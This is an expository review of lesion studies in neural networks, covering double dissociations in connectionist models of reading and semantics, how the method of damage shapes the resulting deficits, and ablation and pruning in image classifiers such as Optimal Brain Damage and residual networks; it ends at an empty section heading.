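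Suppose that lesions impair two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the two scores varies from lesion to lesion with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A difference of at least 20 points in a given direction is then 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and occurs in about 0.6% of lesions. Out of 1,000 lesions, about six would leave the score on task A at least 20 points higher than the score on task B, and about six would do the reverse. A researcher who published one lesion from each group would appear to have discovered two modules.

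Researchers could detect the mistake only by examining many patients with similar injuries, including those without an interesting deficit. Retesting the same patients would not reveal it, because the randomness lies in which connections each injury destroyed, so each patient would score much the same every time. Bullinaria notes that the best-known patients are naturally the ones with the clearest dissociations, which makes it harder to compare such a range of patients.

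Chance differences are also smaller in larger networks. If the network had four times as many units, each with a proportionally smaller effect, the standard deviation would fall to about 4 points. A difference of 20 points would then be five standard deviations from the mean, and would occur in each direction in about three out of every ten million lesions. Chance is therefore a good explanation for double dissociations in small networks, but it doesn't explain large differences in big networks well unless the damage is concentrated on a few influential units.

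A consistent advantage for one task also makes double dissociations rarer. If regular items had an average advantage of 8 points in the original example, about one lesion in 15 would favour them by at least 20 points, but only about one in 4,300 would favour irregular items by as much. Researchers can calculate how often each deficit should appear by chance and compare this with the cases they find. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* concludes only that a double dissociation in a connectionist model may not be evidence of separate functions or mechanisms, and that similar caution is needed with people.

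Malharin and colleagues built a network with letter units connected directly to meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten versions of it on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then copied each version ten times and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one of the two sets of connections. After damage to the connections from the letters, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. After damage to the connections among the meaning units, almost every copy did worse on concrete words.

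They regard the first result as a double dissociation without modularity. But they counted any copy that did worse on one type of word, however small the difference, and with 100 copies some are likely to do worse on each type by chance. The network was also small. Each word switches on at most four letter units, one for each position, so a meaning unit receives all its information about the spelling through at most four connections. Removing 10% of the connections cuts at least one of those four for about a third of the meaning units. A meaning unit usually receives signals from many more meaning units than letter units, which may be why damage to the connections between meaning units had more uniform effects.

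The scoring also complicates the second result. Malharin and colleagues measured the distance between the network's output and the correct meaning, which tends to be larger for words with more features. If a word loses a quarter of its features, the distance is 2 for a word with 16 features but only 1 for a word with four. Concrete words had more features, so part of their apparent deficit may come from the measure. The usual disadvantage for abstract words after damage near the letters is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

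### Comparing deficits with known roles

In all of these studies, the modellers mainly looked at what the networks got wrong. Medler and colleagues also recorded from the intact networks to find out what each hidden unit did. They trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task and removed each network's 16 hidden units one at a time. An average of 4.8 units per network mainly impaired exceptions when removed, and 3.9 mainly impaired regular patterns. Removing any of the other units had no effect or about the same effect on both.

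Medler and colleagues analysed one network in detail. Three of its hidden units detected the exceptional patterns, and removing any one of them increased errors on exceptions by 31 to 50 percentage points more than errors on regular patterns. Ten other units each represented a single bit of the input. Removing any one of nine of these increased errors on regular patterns by 25 to 43 points more than errors on exceptions, while removing the tenth harmed both kinds of pattern equally or not at all. The researchers could identify no role for the last three units, and removing them made little or no difference. Across the units, the researchers' measure of how selectively a unit responded accounted for 78% of the variation in errors.

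So the deficits did reflect the network's organisation, but they would have been a poor guide to what the units did. The units whose loss mainly impaired regular patterns represented individual bits. Calling them "rule units" would be wrong, because the network also needs those bits for exceptions, where it copies the first five and reverses the rest.

Medler and colleagues found the same thing on their logic problems. The fifth hidden unit responded to two kinds of problem, but the deficit from removing it revealed only one of them. The units in this network responded only to a narrow range of net inputs. Medler and colleagues also trained a network of ordinary sigmoid units on the same problems. Removing one unit caused 167 errors on "or" problems and none on "not both … and" problems, while removing another caused 144 errors on "not both … and" and none on "or". Both lesions also caused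 errors on "if … then" problems, and recordings from the intact network confirmed that both units responded to these.

The link between a unit's selectivity and damage was much weaker in the sigmoid network, where selectivity accounted for only 13% of the variation in total errors, compared with 81% in the first network. The 13% was not statistically significant. Medler and colleagues concluded that a network can produce a double dissociation only if some of its units specialise in particular tasks (functional localisation). That fits their own networks, but these had at most 16 hidden units each, and Bullinaria's network with frequent exceptions suggests that the conclusion does not hold for every network.

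### When lesions and recordings disagree

Thomas and colleagues used a larger network and took precautions against the problems of small ones. They represented each feature of a verb five times, with random errors in the copies, to give the network 90 input units. It learned 508 verbs: 410 regular ones, 20 like "cut" that don't change in the past tense, 68 like "dig" that change their vowel, and ten like "go" that change completely.

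Competition between the network's two routes during training led each to specialise partly, although neither was assigned a type of verb. The direct route can learn the regular pattern but has difficulty with many exceptions, while the hidden units in the indirect route can handle more complicated relationships. Training changes weights only to correct errors, so once one route produces the right answer for a verb, the other has nothing left to learn.

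The lesions linked regular verbs to the direct route and irregular verbs to the indirect one. But the direct route can also learn a few irregular verbs, especially if the network practises them often, so it isn't necessarily a module for regular verbs.

Neuropsychologists often hope to confirm such a finding with brain imaging. In this network, however, total activity contradicted the lesion results, and the difference between the verbs appeared only in the patterns of activity within the indirect route.

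Thomas and colleagues list several reasons why the methods might also disagree in a brain. A region may be active during a task because it is suppressing a competing response, or because it provides a general resource that the task does not require. Conversely, the cells needed for the task may be active without raising the region's total activity above normal, so imaging misses them. A more sensitive test of behaviour would not solve these problems, because they concern the relationship between the region and the task.

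### The inference that survives

A double dissociation can still show that two lesions differ in more than severity if it meets three conditions: each lesion must do more harm to a different task, more damage must not improve the scores, and the differences must be too large and consistent to be accidents of a few units or patients. When these conditions are met, the two tasks depend to different degrees on whatever the lesions changed. This is true of the two pathways in Plaut and Shallice's network, the two routes in Thomas and colleagues' network, and Bullinaria's network with frequent exceptions, where the lesions differed in kind but not in place.

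This is a much weaker conclusion than the existence of two modules. It leaves open how many parts the system has, what they do, and whether there are any boundaries between them. Bullinaria's example is the visual cortex, which is laid out like a map of what a person sees. Injuries to different places in it can make patients blind in different parts of the visual field. This is a double dissociation, but the map has no natural division into modules.

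The pattern of deficits can also rule out a specific model, and a single dissociation may be enough. Chater points out that patients like WB, who can still read real words but can no longer read invented ones, are a challenge for some connectionist models of reading. He concludes that researchers should judge each deficit on its merits, together with other evidence, and that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering how the mind is organised.

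## Whether the kind of damage matters, 1991 to 2020

Modellers looking for double dissociations mostly compared lesions in different parts of a network. Lesions can also differ in what they do to the network, such as cutting connections or adding noise to them. In *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models* (1991), the neurologist Steven Small complained that modellers took great trouble to make their architectures anatomically plausible but then chose biologically implausible ways to damage them.

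Small distinguished focal damage, which destroys one well-defined area, as a stroke does, from diffuse damage, which affects many scattered cells, as Alzheimer's disease does. Aphasia, the loss of language, typically follows a stroke, yet one modeller had imitated it by adding noise to a network's connections. Hinton and Shallice had removed random connections to imitate a reading disorder that also usually comes from a focal injury. Small pointed out that even removing hidden units is focal only if the units are next to each other.

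Small's taxonomy of lesions involves three choices. The modeller first decides whether to damage units, weights or activation functions, then selects which ones by their place in the network or their value, and finally chooses whether to delete them, weaken them, strengthen them, reset them to an earlier value or add noise. Some options that look arbitrary have a biological reason. Small suggested damaging whatever falls in one corner of a drawing of the network, because strokes follow the layout of blood vessels rather than the boundaries between functions. He also suggested damaging only negative weights, because some inhibitory connections in the brain differ anatomically from excitatory ones.

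Small compared focal and diffuse damage in a network that identifies an object in an image and locates it. The network had a separate subnetwork for each task, and the two shared only their input units. In people, focal brain damage can leave someone able to name an object but unable to guide a hand to it. Alzheimer's disease usually impairs object recognition first, and spatial problems come later and are milder. Similarly, damage to one subnetwork impaired that subnetwork's task, while diffuse damage impaired both tasks but affected object recognition more. Small concluded that Alzheimer's disease might impair recognition first even if it does not target the brain areas responsible for recognition.

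The focal result follows from the wiring, since damage inside one subnetwork cannot affect the other's output. The diffuse result is more informative, but it is a single dissociation and may mean only that recognition was the more fragile task in this network. Small also averaged over lesions that deleted, weakened or added noise to different parts, so his experiment shows the effect of spreading the damage, not of choosing one method over another.

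### Reasons to think it does not matter

Plaut and Shallice considered the simplicity of network lesions an advantage. Removing units or connections was a "relatively atheoretical" way to imitate an injury, whereas modellers using conventional programs had to make specific assumptions about how damage affects each component. This is an advantage only if the way the network is damaged makes little difference to the result. In their reading networks, cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to weights produced equivalent deficits, which they attributed to the distortion of attractors.

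Bullinaria and Chater compared five methods of damage in networks trained on rules and exceptions, and attributed the differences in results to chance. According to Guest and colleagues, Bullinaria and Chater found that scaling down the weights was the least noisy approximation to the other methods in larger networks. Most later modellers used one method and did not discuss the choice.

Bullinaria's account of margins gives a good reason to expect this equivalence. The items whose net input is closest to the threshold should fail first, whether the damage shrinks the net inputs, as cutting and scaling do, or pushes them up and down, as noise does. But this argument assumes that a given lesion disturbs all items about equally.

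### Two diseases and one network

Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, used two diseases to challenge the equivalence. Both centre on the front of the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Herpes encephalitis often impairs knowledge of living things most, as it did in Warrington and Shallice's patients. Semantic dementia, a progressive disease that destroys knowledge of what words and things mean, rarely has this effect. Researchers had tested 30 patients with semantic dementia using suitable controls, and only one did worse on living things.

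Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested seven patients with each disease, choosing groups that scored about equally well at matching spoken words to pictures. On a longer naming test, the encephalitis patients named 61% of animals and 83% of artefacts (man-made objects). The four dementia patients who took this test named 45% of animals and 40% of artefacts.

The network had visual units, verbal units and a "hub" of hidden units between them, and every hub unit helped represent every concept. It learned 30 living things and 30 artefacts, with each set divided into six groups of five, such as dogs or boats. The groups of living things shared many properties with one another, while the groups of artefacts shared few.

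Lambon Ralph and colleagues then damaged the connections into, out of and within the hub, either by removing a random share of them or by adding a random amount to every weight. They adjusted the damage until the network's word–picture matching score was as close as possible to a particular patient's, then tested its naming without further adjustment. This makes it unlikely that one method did more harm overall than the other.

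Removing connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts equally, as in semantic dementia. Noise impaired the naming of animals more, as in encephalitis. Lambon Ralph and colleagues attributed this to a difference between "dimmed" and "distorted" representations. Noise distorts a pattern without weakening it, so the network confuses similar items, and animals are more similar to one another than artefacts are. Removing connections both distorts and weakens the pattern. The similarity among animals then also helps, because they share a broad basin of attraction that can guide a weak pattern to roughly the right place.

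They had chosen noise because they expected it to produce the encephalitis pattern, so its success was weak evidence. They therefore derived three predictions and checked them against the patients:

- **Fewer names in dementia.** At the same level of comprehension, dementia patients should name fewer pictures, and they did.
- **Different errors.** Encephalitis patients should more often give the name of a similar thing, such as "dog" for a fox. Dementia patients should more often give no name or a general one, such as "animal". This was also correct.
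- **No category effect for specific names.** Breeds of dog are similar to one another, but so are makes of car. Encephalitis patients should therefore find specific names, such as "kingfisher" or "Rolls-Royce", about equally hard for animals and artefacts. They named 28% and 34%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The second prediction is the most useful because it concerns the kind of error, not just the number. The third is harder to judge, since a test with seven patients and 14 pictures per category could easily miss a modest difference. Still, the gap on this test was much smaller than the 22-point gap on the longer naming test, and the patient with the best score named exactly half the pictures in each category.

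The patients' brain damage also differed in location. In *Temporal lobe lesions and semantic impairment* (2007), Noppeney and colleagues compared four encephalitis patients with six dementia patients and found that the encephalitis patients had lost tissue mainly towards the middle of the brain. *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* describes an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disturb different regions of the same people's brains. Depending on the region, the pulses impaired either knowledge of one category or knowledge in general. The category effect was the reverse of the one in encephalitis, so the experiment doesn't explain those patients' deficits, but it shows that changing only the location can produce a selective deficit.

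Lambon Ralph and colleagues acknowledged that their units and connections do not correspond directly to brain tissue. They also suggested that time might explain the difference, since semantic dementia gets steadily worse, whereas their encephalitis patients had at least 18 months to relearn after leaving hospital. By 2017, members of the same group had also proposed that the two diseases damage different pathways and that the network then relearns.

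### One successful replication and one failure

Guest and colleagues trained the hub network on two other sets of items. They took one from teaching software released by James McClelland, one of the network's original designers, and generated the other from a template in the first description of the network, published in 2004. For each category, the template gives the probability that an item has each feature. The original 2007 simulation used a different set, so the experiment tests how far the result generalises, not whether that simulation was correct.

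Both sets had 48 items, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects. Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each set and damaged every network ten times at each level of severity. For each kind of damage, they plotted naming accuracy against severity and measured the area between the curves for artefacts and animals. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for this area, which is positive if the network named artefacts better and negative if it named animals better.

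| Damage | Software set | Template set |
|---|---|---|
| Connections cut | −0.001 to 0.007: no clear difference | −0.022 to −0.016: artefacts worse |
| Noise on weights | 0.068 to 0.079: animals worse | 0.014 to 0.026: animals worse |
| Hub units removed | 0.001 to 0.014: animals worse | −0.019 to −0.006: artefacts worse |
| Weights scaled down | 0.007 to 0.014: animals worse | −0.017 to −0.011: artefacts worse |

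The software set reproduced the 2007 result. With the template set, noise still impaired animals more than artefacts, though by much less, while cutting connections impaired artefacts more. A neuropsychologist would associate greater impairment of artefacts with the rarer patients who have lost knowledge of objects, not with semantic dementia or encephalitis.

The template gives only probabilities, so Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from it. On average, cutting connections still favoured animals (−0.012, standard deviation 0.006) and noise still favoured artefacts (0.039, standard deviation 0.019). The averages for removing units and scaling weights were within one standard deviation of zero, so the last two results in the right-hand column may depend on the particular set. Changing the length of training or the learning rate did not remove the difference between the software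 and template sets.

### The number of features

Crowding could not explain why the two sets gave different results, because the attractors for animals were closer together than those for artefacts by about the same margin in both sets. The sets did differ in the number of features per animal, which was about 42 in the software set and 36 in the template set. Artefacts had roughly 25 features each in both sets.

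The number of features matters because it affects how large the weights must be. Suppose, to simplify, that the unit for a name has to receive a total input of 4 from the item's features. If an animal has 36 features and an artefact has 25, the weights must average 4/36 for the animal and 4/25 for the artefact.

| Damage | Average input, either item | Standard deviation, animal | Standard deviation, artefact |
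|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of connections cut at random | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each weight | 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The animal's input is spread over more connections, so it varies less when connections are cut. But it varies more when noise is added, because it includes 36 random errors instead of 25. Having more features therefore makes the animal's name safer from cuts but less safe from noise. The argument for equivalence fails here because the damage does not disturb all items equally.

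In supplementary experiments, Guest and colleagues tested the effects of similarity and the number of features separately. They scrambled the features so that animals still had more of them but no longer resembled one another. Cutting connections then impaired artefacts more, as in the simplified case, but noise impaired animals and artefacts about equally, so the simplified case is not the whole explanation. When they instead gave all categories about the same number of features and made only the artefacts similar to one another, both kinds of damage impaired artefacts more.

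Similarity therefore made items fragile whatever the damage, while extra features protected them mainly against the loss of connections. Cutting connections affects animals and artefacts equally only if these two effects balance. In one attempt to reproduce the software set's results, Guest and colleagues gave the template's animals more shared features, bringing each animal to about 45 features. This protected the animals too well, so they still survived the loss of connections better than artefacts. A set with about 40 features per animal and stronger similarity between animals did reproduce the results.

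Guest and colleagues also questioned whether cutting connections "dims" a representation, because about half of the weights were negative and cutting connections therefore removes inhibition as well as excitation. This objection is not decisive, because a unit that should be on has a positive net input, and removing a random share of its connections reduces that input on average, even if many of the weights are negative. The results for scaling are a bigger problem for the explanation. Scaling weakens every signal without distorting it at random, so it should be the purest form of dimming, yet its effect on the two categories changed direction between the two training sets.

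Attractors are also unnecessary for a network to respond differently to noise and to cut connections. Guest and colleagues trained a feed-forward network, which has no attractors, on the same two sets. Noise impaired its performance more on living things, and cutting connections impaired it more on artefacts. Attractors may still explain other effects of damage.

### Making tea and coffee

Their second case was a network that Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut had trained to make tea and coffee in a simulated kitchen. At each step, the network receives a description of the objects it is looking at and holding, and chooses an action such as "pick up". Context units carry forward the hidden activity from the previous step, so the network can keep track of what it is doing. It learned two 20-step ways of making tea and four 37-step ways of making coffee.

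Botvinick and Plaut had added noise to the activations of their network's context units. The network then made errors like those of people with action disorganisation syndrome, a disorder in which brain injury disrupts everyday sequences of actions. Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies of the network and compared this noise with four other kinds of damage: noise on weights, cut connections, removed context units and scaled weights.

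All the kinds of damage except scaling had similar effects. Errors tended to occur between subtasks, such as after adding sugar and before adding cream. Mild damage mostly disrupted whole subtasks, while severe damage disrupted the steps within them. Scaling caused no errors until the weights fell below 0.88 of their original values for coffee or 0.49 for tea. Below those levels, the network left out subtasks but made no other kind of error.

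Guest and colleagues suggest that the other four methods were equivalent because the two tasks had the same number of input features, whereas animals and artefacts had different numbers. They did not test this by giving the tasks different numbers of features.

The training set still influenced the errors. With mild to moderate damage, the network tended to omit subtasks when making coffee and to insert unwanted ones when making tea. Guest and colleagues argue that damage makes the network confuse the two drinks, which were the only ones it had learned. Tea has no cream, so a network that drifts from coffee to tea leaves the cream out, and one that drifts from tea to coffee adds it. Botvinick and Plaut had compared the frequent omissions in coffee-making with those of patients. Guest and colleagues expect that a network trained on many more tasks would mainly make insertions instead. If so,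 the match with patients depends on the network having learned so few tasks.

### Checks for a lesion study

A deficit can therefore reflect the training items as much as the damaged part. Guest and colleagues call this a problem of credit assignment: the architecture, the training set and the method of damage all affect the result, and a single simulation cannot separate them. Their experiments and those of Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest several checks:

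- **Vary the training items.** If the result concerns two categories, the experimenter should equalise their numbers of features and their similarity, one at a time. New sets drawn from the same template show whether the result depends on one particular set.
- **Vary the kind of damage.** If several kinds give the same deficit, the simulation can't show which of them a disease resembles. If they give different deficits, the choice of damage is part of the theory and needs its own evidence.
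- **Remove the supposed cause.** An explanation based on attractors needs a comparison with a network that has none.
- **Train several networks and vary their starting weights.** In Guest and colleagues' version of another network of concepts, severe damage reversed the difference between animals and artefacts on one measure. The reversal disappeared when the range of starting weights was ten times wider.
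- **Match severity by performance.** Removing 20% of connections and adding a given amount of noise are not comparable doses, so Lambon Ralph and colleagues matched the damage on one task before comparing results on another.
- **Treat extreme damage with caution.** After Guest and colleagues cut every connection in the network of concepts, it gave the same living thing as its answer to every input. Only the bias weights, which they had exempted from damage, still affected the output.
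- **Test each item more than once.** Changed weights affect an item in the same way every time, whereas fresh noise on activations affects it differently on each trial.
- **Publish the training items and settings along with the code.** The first description of the hub network did not contain enough detail for others to replicate it.

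## Removing units from pattern-recognition networks, 1989 to 2020

Engineers began removing parts of networks to make them smaller. A small network runs faster, and it often does better on new examples because it has less room to memorise the ones it was trained on. But small networks can be hard to train from scratch, so engineers train a larger network than they need, remove the parts that contribute least and retrain what remains. This is called pruning. To choose what to remove, they have to know how much worse the network would do without each part. Connectionists were measuring the same deficit for other reasons.

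### Estimating a deficit without making the lesion

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1989), called the deficit from removing unit i its relevance, ρᵢ, and defined it as the rise in the network's error. Measuring this directly takes a pass through all the training examples for every unit, so they estimated it from the intact network. Imagine a dial α that multiplies the number a unit sends out. At 1 the unit works normally, and at 0 it might as well not be there. Backpropagation can calculate, for all units together, how steeply the error changes as each dial moves away from 1. If the error kept changing at that rate all the way to 0, the slope would give the whole deficit:

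ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, measured at αᵢ = 1

The error rarely changes at a constant rate, so estimated relevance can differ greatly from true relevance. In one test, a network had four inputs but needed only the first, which had a true relevance of 5.36 and an estimated relevance of 0.46. The estimate was still useful for pruning, where only the order matters, because both measures put the other three inputs close to zero. The weights were a worse guide to which inputs the network needed. The second input had a weight of 1.23, compared with 3.15 for the first, because it was correlated with the right answer, even though the network could do without it.

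The estimate also depends on how one measures error. Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks to reduce the squared error, but it was a poor basis for calculating relevance. Turning a unit's dial has the same effect as scaling all its outgoing weights, and at the end of training no small change in the weights reduces the squared error. The slope is then close to zero for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky therefore calculated relevance from the absolute difference between the output and the right answer.

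### The derivation of Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), solved the same problem for single weights by using the curvature of the error, which is the rate at which its slope changes. If each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the error changes by

δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (over pairs i ≠ j) + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error for weight i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and hᵢⱼ measures how far the effect of changing one weight depends on another. Three assumptions simplify this:

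- Training has reached a minimum of the error, so every slope gᵢ is zero.
- The effects of removing several weights add up, so the terms for pairs of weights can go.
- The error is nearly quadratic around the minimum, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

Only ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² is left. Removing weight k takes it from uₖ to 0, so δuₖ = −uₖ, and the predicted increase in error, which Le Cun and colleagues called the weight's saliency, is

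sₖ = ½ hₖₖ uₖ²

Dropping the pairs also makes the calculation practical. Including them would give about 6.5 million terms for the network's roughly 2,600 adjustable weights, while calculating the curvatures alone takes about as much work as one round of backpropagation.

A network with two weights shows how the formula works. Let the output be u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, and let the error be half the average squared difference from the right answer. The curvature for each weight is then the average square of its input, so a weight matters more if its input is usually strong.

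| Weight | Value | Curvature | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2 | 0.1 | ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2 |
| u₂ | 0.5 | 4 | ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 |

An engineer who removed the smallest weight first would remove u₂, and the error would rise by 0.5 instead of 0.2.

The error in this example is quadratic, so both predictions are exact when only one weight is removed. For removing both, the formula predicts an increase of 0.7, but the true increase is 0.7 + h₁₂u₁u₂, where h₁₂ is the average product of the two inputs. If h₁₂ is 0.6, the error rises by 1.3. If h₁₂ is −0.6, the two contributions largely cancel in the intact network, and removing both raises the error by only 0.1, less than removing either alone. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the terms for pairs of weights and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

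Le Cun and colleagues tested their method on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. The predicted error agreed well with the actual error until they had removed about 800 weights, or 30%. After that the error rose faster than predicted. When they retrained the network, they could remove about 1,500 weights, or 60%, and it still did almost as well as before on both the digits it was trained on and new ones.

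They also used saliency to find larger parts of an earlier network that could be removed, and deleted an entire layer. The squared error became ten times as large on the training digits and 50% larger on new digits, but the network misclassified fewer of the new digits.

### Low relevance does not mean no function

Mozer and Smolensky described a unit with low relevance but an obvious job. A network had to switch its output on if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. It learned to use one hidden unit for the rule about A and B and the other for the exception. Over 100 networks, the rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Pruning would remove the exception unit first and leave a network that was right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. But no other unit did the exception unit's job, and its relevance was low only because the network rarely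 needed it.

When Mozer and Smolensky used the squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher, at 0.033 compared with 0.029. The network had learned the exception last and still made its largest error on it, and this one input dominated the estimate.

Relevance is an average over the training examples. If removing a unit adds an error of d on a fraction p of the examples and does nothing on the rest, its relevance is p × d. A unit whose removal adds a large error on one example in 1,000 therefore gets the same score as one whose removal adds a thousandth of that error on every example. This suited Mozer and Smolensky when they wanted to describe a network by simple rules, because they were willing to give up some accuracy for a shorter description. Anyone who wants to know what each unit does would miss the rare examples on which a unit matters.

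Retraining can also hide what a part did, as happened in the exclusive-or network. In the two-weight example with h₁₂ at 0.6, removing u₁ raises the error by 0.2. If retraining then moves u₂ from 0.5 to 0.8, the increase shrinks to 0.02.

In another of Mozer and Smolensky's tasks, a network had to sort drawings of trains into two groups using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough. Pruning reduced the inputs to one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while removing inputs at random would do so only 9.5% of the time. Some runs discarded features that others kept.

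### Deleting layers from residual networks

By the mid-2010s, image classifiers could have more than 100 layers. In a traditional network, each layer replaces the signal it receives with a new one. The blocks of a residual network, each made up of a few layers, add something to the signal instead:

output of block i = its input + fᵢ(its input)

Each block in a residual network adds the output of its layers, fᵢ, to its input, so if someone deletes fᵢ, the input still passes through unchanged. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from a trained network with 110 layers, arranged in 54 blocks, and tested it without retraining on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Deleting most blocks made no noticeable difference, and deleting one of the few that reduce the image's resolution had only a modest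 effect. In contrast, deleting any single layer from VGG, a traditional 15-layer network, reduced its accuracy to chance.

Veit and colleagues explained this by counting routes. A signal can pass through each block or bypass it, so a network of 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ routes from input to output. Deleting one block closes half of them, whereas deleting a layer of VGG closes the only route. Deleting ten blocks leaves about one route in a thousand, but long routes are less likely to survive than short ones. About 10% of the routes through ten blocks remain, compared with about 0.04% of those through 27. Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the signal that adjusts the weights in training comes from routes of 5 to 17 blocks, so the network may depend mainly on these.

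The routes are not fully independent, because each block works on the sum of everything that reaches it and the blocks are nonlinear. The damage also grows as more blocks are removed. The network got about 6% of the photographs wrong when intact, about 20% with ten blocks removed, and far more with 20 removed.

Neither result is strong evidence of what a particular layer does. After a deletion, the next layer of VGG receives a kind of signal it never received in training, so the network would probably fail even if the deleted layer had done very little. In the residual network, the next block receives almost its usual signal, so deleting a block can have no noticeable effect even if the block did useful work. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have the same bypasses, and researchers have since repeated the test on them.

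### Do selective units matter more?

Many studies of image classifiers had searched for units with an obvious preference, such as a unit that responds to one kind of object. It seemed natural to assume that such units were especially important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They measured each unit's selectivity as

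selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to a single class scores 1. If its average activity is 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else, it scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the error on new images increased. In networks trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In networks trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. Depth could have produced some of this negative correlation, because later layers contain more selective units and ablations there do less harm. When they analysed each layer separately, they still found a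 negative relationship in the early layers but none in the later ones. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units might be misleading.

In these image classifiers, a "unit" is a whole filter, which detects the same pattern at every position in the image. Morcos and colleagues also tried setting each filter to its average activity, which did more harm than setting it to zero. One possible reason is that many filters are inactive most of the time, so their average is a value they rarely take.

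Morcos and colleagues also used ablation to compare whole networks. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". Such labels have no pattern, so a network can only memorise them. All the networks classified nearly every training image correctly, but when the researchers removed units in random order, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost their accuracy after far fewer removals. Their explanation was that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing units at random is more likely to damage something the network relies on.

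The same difference appeared among networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 of them with various settings and measured how well each withstood the removal of more and more units. The networks that withstood it better were also more accurate on new images, with a correlation of 0.914. Lesions can therefore distinguish networks that have the same score on their training images, although Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had tested this only on simple sets of images.

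Training can make a network resistant to damage. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step. Networks trained with it withstood the loss of about that share, but when more units were removed, the networks that had memorised their labels quickly failed. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of what it has memorised.

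### One class among hundreds

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters overall, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They ablated units in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on photographs of waterfalls by 50 points.

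These figures are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes. Even if a network went from recognising every bedroom to recognising none, its overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365, or 0.27 percentage points. Morcos and colleagues had measured importance across all classes together, so a unit vital to one class could look unimportant.

Zhou and colleagues scored each unit by the class whose accuracy fell most when the unit was removed. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer (the last layer of filters), that drop was over ten points. By this measure, more selective units were more important. The measure inflates the figures a little, because the worst of 365 class results will look bad after almost any disturbance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units instead of single units. The worst-hit class then lost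 less accuracy, so the losses from removing single units were not just what any lesion of that size would cause.

They also trained a simple program to predict which class removing a unit would harm most, using only measurements from the intact network. After training on three networks, the program predicted the correct class for about 38% of the units in two others, which had started from different random weights. The measurements therefore contained information about the effect of a lesion, although most of the predictions were wrong.

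Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered the network's accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

### Lesions that improve a score

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, removing units slightly raised accuracy on some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Richard Meyes and colleagues, reports larger gains in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network had 20 units in its first hidden layer and ten in its second, and it classified 94.6% of digits correctly. Removing one of the 20 units lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%. They suggest that training had traded errors on a few 5s for correct answers on many other digits.

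The higher score for the digit 5 may have a simpler explanation. The score is the share of 5s that the network calls "5", and it doesn't count other digits that the network calls "5" by mistake. A network that always answered "5" would therefore score 100%. If the missing unit had mainly supported other answers, removing it would make the network answer "5" more often, whether or not the image was a 5. To tell whether the network had become better at recognising 5s, one would also have to count the mistakes.

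Removing the unit with the largest overall effect lowered the network's accuracy by 44.5 points, and by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered it by only 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. The second unit's role is much easier to describe, but the network depended more on the first. The network could sometimes compensate for the loss of a single unit. For one pair of units, it still recognized more than half of the 6s when either unit was removed alone, but misclassified those same 6s when both were removed.

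Meyes and colleagues also damaged a much larger classifier and retrained it. When it lost a quarter of the filters in one of its two most important layers, a single pass through the training images brought it back to within one point of its original score. With about 80% of a layer's filters gone, it came within four points. Before retraining, the network had depended on these filters more than on those in any other layer, but an engineer who saw only the recovery could reasonably call them dispensable.

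### Ski resorts, trees and doors

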